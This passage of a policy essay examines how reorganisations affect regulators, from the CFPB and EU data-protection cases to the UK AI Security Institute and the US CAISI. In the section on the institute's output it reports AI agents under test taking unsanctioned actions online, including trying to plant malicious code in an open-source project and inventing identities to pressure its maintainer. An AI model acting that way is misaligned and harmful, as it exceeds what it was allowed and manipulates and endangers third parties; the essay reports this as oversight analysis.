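In October 2020 the CFPB's director, Kathy Kraninger, changed who could open an investigation. Until then, the enforcement office could open one on its own, according to American Banker's *CFPB staff shake-up seen hampering investigations*. If it disagreed with the supervision side over whether to investigate a firm, a committee on which each side had a vote decided. Under the change, a policy office that had previously dealt only with supervision would decide which investigations to open and make the final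 enforcement decisions, while the enforcement office would still do the investigating.

Bryan Schneider, the official who planned the change, said the two sides were spending too much time arguing over which firms to examine or investigate, and that this had damaged morale. The plan followed a six-month review that included interviews with at least 120 staff. Critics noted that the plan came less than three weeks before a presidential election. Senator Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, saw it as an attempt to weaken enforcement. Jenny Lee, a former enforcement lawyer at the bureau, objected that enforcement staff would not be present when others decided their caseload. Schneider said that only 18% to 20% of the staff surveyed supported the change.

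The bureau was on course to bring more new enforcement actions in 2020 than in any of the previous five years. But cases take time to build, so the 2020 total reflected investigations opened under the old arrangement. If the change led the bureau to open fewer investigations, enforcement actions would have fallen a year or two later.

This was a very small reorganisation. It needed no Act of Congress, changed none of the bureau's powers and came with a promise that no employee's pay would change. It would also have been easy to reverse. Richard Cordray, the bureau's first director, said that whatever was "badly done" so late in a presidential term would be "easily undone".

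In 2025 the Trump administration went much further. In February the acting director, Russell Vought, told staff to stop nearly all their work. In April the bureau tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees, but a federal judge, Amy Berman Jackson, blocked the dismissals. In July Congress nearly halved the limit on the bureau's funding. Only Congress can abolish the bureau, because a statute created it, but the mass dismissals would have had much the same effect by leaving almost nobody to use its legal powers.

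### Independence and democratic control

The best-known argument for independent regulators concerns long-term investment. Suppose a phone network would cost £1 billion to build, last 20 years and cost £30 million a year to run. Ignoring interest, the company building it needs revenue of £80 million a year to break even. The government promises to allow prices that bring in that much, but once the network exists, a minister facing an election may cut prices until it earns only £40 million a year. The company will keep operating because it still covers its running costs, but over 20 years it will recover only £200 million of its £1 billion. A company that foresees this will not build, or will demand much higher prices at the start. The promise is easier to believe if a regulator whose term outlasts the minister's sets the prices.

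A second argument is that independence protects decisions from lobbying. A company with a case before the regulator can offer a minister things that matter less to an official with a fixed term, such as campaign money or a factory in a marginal seat. Slaughter said in an interview before the ruling that preserving the FTC's independence was vital, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Stigler's work on capture is a reason for caution, because an industry can also win over a regulator that no minister controls.

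Data protection regulators have an additional need for independence because the government is one of the bodies they must supervise. For example, a tax office that loses personal records should not have a say in whether the official investigating it keeps the job.

However, regulators write rules and impose fines, and voters cannot remove them. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in Slaughter that removable officials remain "accountable to the President, and the President to the people", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. Without the power to remove officials, a party that wins an election on a promise to regulate differently may spend years facing regulators the losing side appointed. Governments also need to be able to redesign the state. If no regulator's head could ever lose a post through a merger, telecoms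 and broadcasting might have been regulated separately long after their technologies had merged.

Protecting a regulator's independence can also entrench the appointee of a government that undermined that independence. The head of Hungary's new authority had a nine-year term, longer than two parliamentary terms, and the government cited that head's independence as the reason it could not restore Jóri. A later government with different views would have had to respect the same term.

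The EU Court sees the threat of early dismissal as distorting a regulator's decisions, while the US Supreme Court sees the power to dismiss as keeping a regulator accountable. The EU's compromise seems better for most regulators, because it lets a government change a regulator's structure immediately and its people a little later. In Hungary the wait would have been 33 months. This would burden a newly elected government, but it would do much less harm than permanently losing a regulator's ability to rule against ministers.

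### Telling a merger from a pretext

Governments seldom admit that they are reorganising a regulator to remove someone, and a sincere merger can still be a convenient opportunity to do so. The most useful evidence is whether the reform lets current office-holders finish their terms, because a government that mainly wants a better structure has little reason to cut those terms short. Hungary's law did not offer Jóri this, although the government said he would have refused the new post anyway. Spain dropped transitional rules that it had used two years earlier. One innocent explanation is that a merged board cannot easily seat the members of eight old ones, but Spain could have replaced them gradually.

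It also matters whether the reorganisation changed the regulator's work. Spain's merger combined eight bodies, so it cannot have been only a way to remove two people. In Hungary, a new authority replaced an office that had the same tasks. Péterfalvi argued in the 2015 report that the change was substantial, because the old supervisors had relied on persuasion while the authority could impose fines. But Parliament could have given Jóri's office the same power, and only 30 of the 3,030 cases the authority registered in 2014 led to formal administrative procedures.

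The timing of a reorganisation can suggest a motive but rarely proves one. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal* reports that Jóri had conducted high-profile investigations into the government's handling of personal data before the government proposed the new law. He also sued several governing-party politicians for defamation in 2011 and lost at least the case against Tibor Navracsics, according to the Hungarian government's *Tibor Navracsics wins lawsuit against András Jóri in court of second instance*. Relations were clearly bad, but Hungary was also rewriting its whole constitution at the time and might have changed the office whoever held it. The 2020 change at the CFPB came suspiciously close to an election, but the review behind it had begun about six months earlier.

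A government's preparations may also indicate its motives. Before the Dutch merger, planners set a savings target that outsiders could later test. A plan with no estimate of costs or benefits is less convincing, but the omission is weak evidence of bad faith because the National Audit Office found the same gap in ordinary British reorganisations.

The new body's later decisions would be the best evidence of its independence, but they are hard to interpret. Hungary's authority did cover some politically sensitive subjects. Its report for 2014 has sections on the extension of the Paks nuclear plant, the financing of election campaigns and the use of spyware by intelligence services. Judging whether it was as willing as Jóri to rule against ministers would require comparing the complaints that each received about public bodies and how each handled them. That comparison would still leave out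 any investigations that the authority was too cautious to start.

Neither EU judgment depended on the government's motive. The Court asked whether the law protected the term of office, whether one of the listed grounds applied, and whether the reform had transitional rules. Judges can answer those questions from the legislation, without deciding what a minister intended. This approach gives a government acting in good faith a clear way to carry out a merger, and it also applies to governments that harm a regulator through carelessness.

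## The UK AI Security Institute since 2023

Both EU judgments depended on laws that protected a regulator's term of office. No such law protects the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks. Since 2023, a minister has renamed the institute in a speech and a prime minister has moved it to another department by announcement, which they could do because it has no statute.

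### From taskforce to institute

Rishi Sunak created the technology department, DSIT, in February 2023. That April the government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models that chatbots run on, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). The AI Safety Institute (2024) recalled that the department employed one AI researcher when the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June. By early September the taskforce had four research partnerships and an advisory board that included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

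In November 2023 Sunak and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, launched the AI Safety Institute at an international summit at Bletchley Park. It took over the taskforce's work and kept the same chair and parent department. The research team kept growing, to two dozen people a few months after the summit and more than 30 by May 2024.

Labour won the election that July and left the institute in DSIT. The institute kept its access to unreleased models under the new government. In November and December it published results from tests of new Anthropic and OpenAI models, which it had carried out with its American counterpart before the models were released.

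### From safety to security

The next technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference. In a letter to the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks, such as AI that helps people make weapons or commit fraud. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, because other programmes in the department covered them. It gained a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office.

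The renaming added crime to the institute's mandate and removed bias, so the OECD is only partly right to describe it as a broadening. The OECD also misdates the renaming to January. National security was already part of the institute's job. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that only governments could run national security tests, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge.

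After it was renamed, the institute continued to do research that would have suited its old name, the AI Safety Institute. In the rest of 2025 it published a test of whether AI systems can copy themselves, several studies of how to control systems that act against their users' wishes, and an experiment on political persuasion with more than 76,000 participants.

The institute also got more money in June 2025, when the government's Spending Review gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Its director, Adam Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had tested more than 30 models by December. It had a research partnership with Google DeepMind, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere had promised to work with it as part of wider agreements with the UK government. Those agreements were with the government as a whole, so they did not obviously depend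 on the survival of one department.

### The end of the technology department

Andy Burnham abolished DSIT in July 2026, in one of his first acts as prime minister. City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’: Burnham slammed over plans to dismantle tech department* reported that the idea came from inside the Cabinet Office. Ben Johnson, a former adviser to DSIT, told the paper that officials there had resented losing the Government Digital Service in 2024. Resentment is at best a partial explanation, because the digital service went to the culture department rather than back to the Cabinet Office.

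The government split DSIT's work three ways:

| New home | Main work received from DSIT |
|---|---|
| Cabinet Office | AI strategy, the use of AI in public bodies, the AI Security Institute |
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | Science and innovation, including the main research funder; the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI firms |
| Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Telecoms, online safety, the Government Digital Service |

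The institute's parent department and minister changed. Liz Kendall, as technology secretary, had been responsible for it along with the rest of DSIT. Kanishka Narayan, a minister of state for AI who attends cabinet, now speaks for it. The institute kept its name, and the government's fact sheet on the changes mentioned no change to its remit. Its exact position was less clear. The fact sheet put it in the Cabinet Office, but a minister told the House of Lords that it would be part of the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines No 10 with parts of the Cabinet Office.

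### The case against the break-up

The Institute for Government criticised the decision within days. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Heloise Dunlop argued that DSIT's creation was a rare reorganisation with a clear logic. The department had struggled for influence at first, and then had to absorb the digital teams that Labour moved there in 2024. Burnham broke it up just as it was getting past these problems, and the new arrangement mostly restored the one from before 2023.

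Dunlop expected a loss of focus because all three successor departments have wider briefs than DSIT. Dunlop also expected expertise to suffer, because DSIT had been able to consider AI alongside other new technologies, the infrastructure they need and the government's own digital services. Coordination was expected to be harder because the AI minister's responsibilities are split between the Cabinet Office and the business department, neither of which runs the Government Digital Service. Dunlop doubted that a place at the centre of government would speed up the use of AI in public services, because the Government Digital Service had struggled to modernise them when it was in the Cabinet Office.

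The Commons science committee had concluded that moving digital teams to DSIT in 2024 caused delays which, together with shifting priorities, "hamstrung" the government's digital plan, according to Trendall (2026) in *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*. But the committee also believed that the teams should have stayed in the Cabinet Office. Its findings therefore support Dunlop's view that moving teams is harmful, as well as the government's view that a central location is valuable.

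In the Lords, the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko said a reorganisation like this takes twelve months, long enough for three generations of frontier AI models, and asked for an assurance that the institute would keep its momentum (Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*). The minister, Ruth Anderson, pointed to Narayan's new role.

### The case for the centre

The government argues that AI affects every department, so no single department should be in charge of it. A new AI Taskforce in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet is to run the overall strategy, supported by an adviser to the prime minister. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the present with 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate because laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce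 them. Narayan presented the seat at the cabinet table as a sign that Britain takes AI's risks seriously.

The cabinet seat matters less than it seems, because DSIT's secretary of state was a full member of the cabinet and the institute already had a minister there. The clearer benefit is focus, since Narayan is responsible only for AI, whereas Kendall also had to speak for science, telecoms and online safety. Dom Hallas of the Startup Coalition, a lobby group for new technology firms, thought the abolition "clearly a bad thing" but told City AM that Narayan was the person best placed to make up for it.

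The institute also had a direct line to the prime minister before the move, because its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, doubled as the prime minister's AI adviser. Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became the institute's vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford. The government had not yet chosen a new prime ministerial adviser. From October, she was therefore working for both the institute and No 10 in a smaller capacity, and the Taskforce had lost the adviser who was meant to support it. Her change of roles may have had nothing to do with the reorganisation, but an organisation that relies on a few exceptional people is vulnerable to such departures wherever it sits in government.

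The AI Taskforce is supposed to promote growth and the institute to look for dangers, and both are now part of the centre of government. This looks like the combination that critics blamed for the failures of nuclear and offshore regulators. DSIT already had both aims, so the move did not create the conflict, but it did bring the two groups of officials closer together.

### The committee's questions

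On 3 August the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to the secretaries of state at the three successor departments and asked for answers by 21 August. She asked whether a list published in the media of where DSIT's teams would go was accurate (Markson, 2026, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*). She also asked when each team would complete its move, when ministers would receive their final portfolios, and whether digital infrastructure and online safety would still have dedicated ministers. The uncertainty affected thousands of civil servants. Onwurah saw merit in embedding technology policy across government but worried that the work would become fragmented.

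The institute's staff faced less of this uncertainty because the government had named their destination on 22 July. But the professional body BCS was leading a government-backed group to turn AI auditing into a recognised profession, and Claire Penketh of BCS wrote that it was still waiting to hear which department would be responsible. When Kyle explained the institute's narrower remit, he had left bias and AI assurance, the checking of AI systems by auditors and others, to the department. Seventeen months later the department no longer existed, and neither subject could move to the Cabinet Office as part of the institute's remit.

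### Output before and after the move

The number of posts the AI Security Institute publishes is a rough measure of its output. Its own list has 18 posts from 24 April to 23 July 2026 and nine from 24 July to 26 October. In 2025 it published about nine in each of the same two periods, so summer holidays are unlikely to explain the 2026 fall. However, output after the move was no lower than a year earlier.

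The move is one possible cause, but in the same week, from 25 to 28 July, AI agents that the institute was testing attacked real targets on the internet. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper, which reports 19 cases of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts at two cyber challenges. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that in one of the worst cases, agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no harm.

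The models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the institute had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full abilities. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it had also given them internet access without explicitly telling them what they must not do there. The institute had presumably made these decisions about test design before the reorganisation. It stopped the tests, and on 1 October described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Four of its nine posts after the move dealt with the incident, the security of its testing, or similar behaviour by another model. Repairing its main equipment would have led the institute to publish less in any department.

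The type of output also changed slightly. Between April and July the institute announced a partnership with Microsoft, closer cooperation with its Australian counterpart and a joint statement with Germany. The list includes no new partnerships from the three months after the move, but this may be a gap between announcements.

The institute's access to models seems to have lasted. In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that it had been among a handful of organisations to test Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). In September, after the move and the incident, it published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which made unsanctioned attacks on simulated software suppliers more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Any company that wanted to withdraw had an excuse in August, so this critical evaluation is reassuring. It is weaker evidence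 about access before release, the kind of access that companies could most easily delay.

### The letter of 29 November

On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter. They wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far it would go, but believed that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

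The next day, Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He had the institute publish the letter that afternoon and announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The institute was to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

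This is the best evidence so far for the government's side, since a warning from a technical unit reached the prime minister and changed the government's plans within a day. But the institute had already raised the concern in May, while still in DSIT, in a report on how AI might become harder to oversee. Burnham also had other reasons to act in November. A cyberattack that he believed AI had assisted had just forced the pensions ministry's services offline, and the G20 presidency was approaching. A similar letter from a unit in DSIT might have had the same effect, especially if Leung had still been advising him full-time.

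The cabinet committee may also help with the coordination problem that Dunlop described, because it can bring together the departments that now share AI policy. But it is equally a sign that the July arrangement was not enough on its own.

A letter that supports the prime minister's plans does not show how independent the institute is. Burnham wanted the warning published, and Narayan had already timed one of the institute's papers to follow the October speech. A better test would be a finding that embarrassed ministers or a company they were courting. The institute's disclosure of the July incident counts in its favour, because the failure was its own and the disclosure came within about two weeks of the move being announced.

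Prime Minister Burnham's office also said the Budget had put another £500 million into testing advanced AI, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. It did not say how much the institute would get. In the earlier announcement, the government gave the institute alone £240 million, more than that £200 million, so the two figures evidently measure different things. It is not yet clear from these statements whether the institute's budget has risen.

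### Does moving whole protect a unit?

The break-up has so far disrupted the institute less than much of the department around it. Its researchers kept their colleagues and projects, whereas Ofcom's managers had to match people from five regulators to new jobs. The institute's staff also knew early where they were going. By contrast, the government combined several units when it transferred digital teams in 2024, and the committee found delays.

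It will take longer to see whether the institute has kept its expertise. Narayan said in October that it had more than a hundred technical experts, over three times as many as in May 2024. But headcount can rise while experienced people leave, as at other reorganised bodies. By December 2025 the institute also had a different director from the two who signed the November letter, so its leadership and its department have changed at the same time. If Tarassenko is right about the twelve months, summer 2027 is the earliest sensible time to compare its staff turnover, the number of models it tests before release and the time it takes to publish results with those of the year before the move.

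Administrative details also took time to update. At the end of November, the footer of the institute's website still described the institute as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, including on the page with de Zoete and Burnikell's letter.

Moving the institute intact does little to reduce the longer-term risk, which comes from its closeness to the prime minister. Sunak founded it, Starmer's government renamed it and Burnham moved it, all within three years. A future prime minister with less interest in AI could cut its budget or move it again, even if it sits at the centre of government. The Government Digital Service, for example, spent years in the Cabinet Office before two successive prime ministers moved it.

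## The US AI institute under three names

Britain's AI institute has changed its name once and its department once since 2023. The American equivalent has had three names but has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. Like the British institute, it has no statutory basis and cannot compel or punish anyone. The Trump administration has therefore been able to put other agencies in charge of the most sensitive testing without abolishing the institute.

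### From safety to super intelligence

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions. Leading AI companies volunteered to share details of their models with it and to follow the government's guidelines on testing, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The institute also wrote advice for developers, including a draft on the risk that people will misuse powerful models. SIIA, a software trade association, commented on that draft in *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), a letter to the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly.

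Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety on the day he returned to office in January 2025. Kelly left the next month, and the institute has lost other staff since. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

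The centre's purpose changed along with its name. NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that the centre would be "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research on commercial AI. By March 2026 it had five areas of focus, according to NIST (2026): spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, making American AI secure to use, and protecting it from adversaries. The first two are promotional, so the centre combines promotion with testing for danger, as the Atomic Energy Commission did, although it has no licensing power.

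The centre got its third name because the government changed its term for AI. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It made "super intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). Trump's science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). By the next afternoon NIST had edited its general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence*. By late October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

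This time the mission hardly changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* opens with the sentence NIST used in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre is to write guidelines, reach voluntary agreements with developers and lead "unclassified evaluations" of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It must also assess foreign systems and defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The centre's web address still contains the initials of its first name.

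### A director for four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre, then dropped Burns within days. According to Mitchell's sources, Burns was still being brought on board when the department chose somebody else. The official explanation was that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the White House had removed Burns four days into the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, said the White House acted when it realised Burns had worked at Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI, and the defence secretary had declared it a supply-chain risk.

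None of these accounts includes a complaint about Burns's competence. A government could reasonably worry about a director who had just left a company whose models the centre tests. But most people who know how to test these models have worked at such companies. The centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns. Axios' *Scoop* reported that Fall resigned after three months. A Commerce official then said the appointment had always been temporary, though in April the department had announced Fall simply as "the next Director". The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but in November the centre still had no permanent head, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was running it as well as the rest of the agency.

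Kelly, Burns and Fall all left within a year and a half. Burns and Fall left between the two renamings, so neither departure was caused by a change of name. Their departures mattered because the government was then deciding who should test the most powerful models, and the centre had nobody in a secure position to argue on its behalf.

### Executive Order 14409

In March 2026 the centre still led the government's testing of AI for threats to national security. It chaired the TRAINS taskforce. Members included the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects secret government systems, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian ones. NIST described the centre as a "central hub" for this work.

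Three months later, on 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which put two of the taskforce's members in charge of the most sensitive part of its work. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. They also had to set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify.

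The same three agencies had to design a voluntary scheme for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before offering the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government can choose those partners together. The order expressly does not authorise any licence or compulsory approval for new models.

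The three agencies only have to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, when they design these arrangements. The NSA's director must consult other bodies, but not Commerce, before deciding whether a model qualifies. The requirement to consult Commerce on the design was itself a late addition, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A May draft left Commerce out and would have given the government 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14.

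The centre had no statutory powers, so the order took none away. Trump created a second testing scheme alongside the centre's and gave it to agencies with much more influence. There were good reasons to involve them. The NSA knows more about hacking than a standards agency does, and a detailed test of how well a model can break into computers may itself be too dangerous to publish. But the order covers only hacking, and the centre remains responsible for biological and chemical dangers, so no single body now sees all of a model's risks.

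The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found gaps in the order, which did not define a covered frontier model, provided no new funding and let developers decline to take part. By late August the NSA was taking a key role in the scheme. Its deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were participating, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026).

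A dispute over Anthropic's models that June suggests the centre's test results carried little weight even inside its own department. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on the Mythos and Fable models. The centre seems to have tested one of them only days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do. Yet Transformer attributed the decision to a struggle among people with access to the president. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a liberal legal institute, argued that the administration's cuts to agencies and openness to outside interests undermined trust in its oversight of AI.

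### The reported halt in publishing

According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported a week after the order that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise but argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre had used its reports to warn American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. In November ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

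That report went too far. The centre's own list of publications includes at least five items since the reported order:

| Published in 2026 | Subject |
|---|---|
| 17 July | GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai |
| 23 July | The hacking ability of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, tested jointly with the UK institute |
| After 14 August | GLM-5.3, also from Z.ai |
| Autumn | Preparing for incidents while training and testing AI |
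| Autumn | Draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people do something they could not do alone, open for comment until February 2027 |

If the pause covered every model, it was short, because CAISI finished its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July and released it on 17 July, a little over five weeks after the Journal's report. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) at its release in June, and about level in overall ability with an OpenAI model from the previous December. It also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop the model from helping to write code that exploits security flaws.

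However, none of the three models was American. A selective halt would suit the administration, because reports on Chinese models support its case for buying American ones. The White House had also instructed NIST, the centre's parent agency, to publish evaluations of Chinese models as appropriate in its AI Action Plan of July 2025.

Reports on American models were already rare. The last item on the centre's list devoted to testing an American company's model is a joint evaluation with the UK institute from the end of 2024, when the centre was still called the AI Safety Institute. The centre's agreements with developers provide for sharing results with them confidentially, which may partly explain why it has published so few. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the UK institute also depends on developers' consent and in September published a critical evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6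 Astra. The June order may have stopped reports on American models that the centre was about to release, but nobody outside the government can tell how many.

The centre still tests American models, and some of the results are published for comparison with Chinese models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the American models best at hacking averaged 28.5. The testers ran the American models with some safeguards switched off, which normally requires the developer's help, so at least some companies were probably still cooperating with one of the two institutes in July.

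### Agreements and money

The centre's agreements with developers have survived better than its leadership. The Congressional Research Service notes that the first ones, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. NIST's outline of its agreements with three leading developers in March 2026 describes the same access. These agreements also let the centre's staff break the companies' terms of service, so they can try to defeat a model's safeguards without risking a ban or a lawsuit. In May the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month the department removed a section about these agreements from its website without saying why. Transformer was told in July that frontier model testing was continuing.

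Renaming the centre did not disturb these agreements, partly because the centre is a unit of NIST, which has its own legal existence. A research agreement with the data company Scale AI was announced in February 2025, before the first renaming, and produced its first published result in October 2026, after the second. The result was DualChem, a set of 600 questions that tests how AI models handle chemistry that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the models often recognised that a question was risky but answered it anyway. Government officials chose the subject of chemistry, one of the areas that Executive Order 14409 left alone.

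The centre's budget has stayed small. Congress allocates it $10 million a year, which ABC News put at about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. Transformer put the British budget at almost six times the American one, because it also counted half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which brings the centre's total this year to about $15 million. The UK institute also has more than three times as many staff. When the loan runs out, the centre will lose a third of its money unless Congress replaces it.

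The difference shows in what developers report. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each credit the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. Money is only one possible reason, since developers decide what to credit and the centre may report some findings to other agencies instead. But a centre with at most a few dozen staff cannot test models for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and also evaluate Chinese models, as thoroughly as a larger one can.

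### The Super Intelligence Force and self-regulation

At the end of September Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House and announced that they had signed a voluntary safety accord, which he called "tremendous self-policing". Five days later he created a taskforce, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy and keep America ahead in AI. It reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

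Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office among its members. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. None of these officials runs the centre or its parent department.

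Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards, as Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules for stockbrokers and fines those who break them. Clayton knows the model well because he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the government agency that supervises the authority. Industry bodies can hire specialists at market rates and revise their rules faster than Congress can change a law, which is an advantage when a technology develops quickly.

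The stockbrokers' body works because the law requires brokers who deal with the public to join it, and a government agency can reject its rules and correct its mistakes. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Six developers have joined the accord, and any of them could presumably leave it. If the six wrote the standards, they might make them too expensive for smaller rivals to meet, which is one reason Stigler expected industries to seek regulation.

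Someone would have to check independently whether such an organisation's members met the standards, and the centre has the agreements and technical staff to do so. But the centre would lose much of its role as the industry's point of contact if companies dealt mainly with their own organisation and, for the most dangerous models, with the NSA. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the accord.

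### Reporting to the White House

In the autumn, the centre's staff were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement. Formally, the centre remained part of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department.

Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please AI companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group on science policy, wants nonpartisan experts to run bodies this powerful. Others think that being closer to the president could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. Transformer heard in July that the centre would play a "crucial" part in voluntary standards for AI models. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, though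 a company may have its own reasons for wanting a tester that cannot compel it to do anything.

The argument for prominence has some merit, because the centre's tests seem to have had little influence when it was further from the White House. A direct line might have brought the results on Mythos and Fable to the people who made the decision, much as the British institute's November letter reached Burnham.

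The British government announced its institute's move, published a fact sheet and had a minister answer questions in Parliament. The American request was private, so Congress has no published order to examine and no minister to question. The centre also has no permanent director to deal with the White House, after officials removed one over a former employer. Its funding depends mainly on Congress, so access to the president does not guarantee a larger budget.

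The evidence so far points more towards a loss of independence than a gain in influence. A report critical of an American model, published over its developer's objections, would be good evidence to the contrary, as would a permanent director who stays for more than three months. Bills now before Congress would establish the centre in law, making it harder for the White House to sideline it again.

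## What protects oversight through a reorganisation, and what AI bodies have

Putting the American centre into statute would give it one of the safeguards that have helped older regulators through a reorganisation. The others are a fixed term for the head, a long preparation period, guarantees for staff, a period when the old and new bodies both operate, a duty to publish, and agreements that bind the successor. Governments usually adopt several at once, so it is hard to say how much each one achieves.

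### The safeguards

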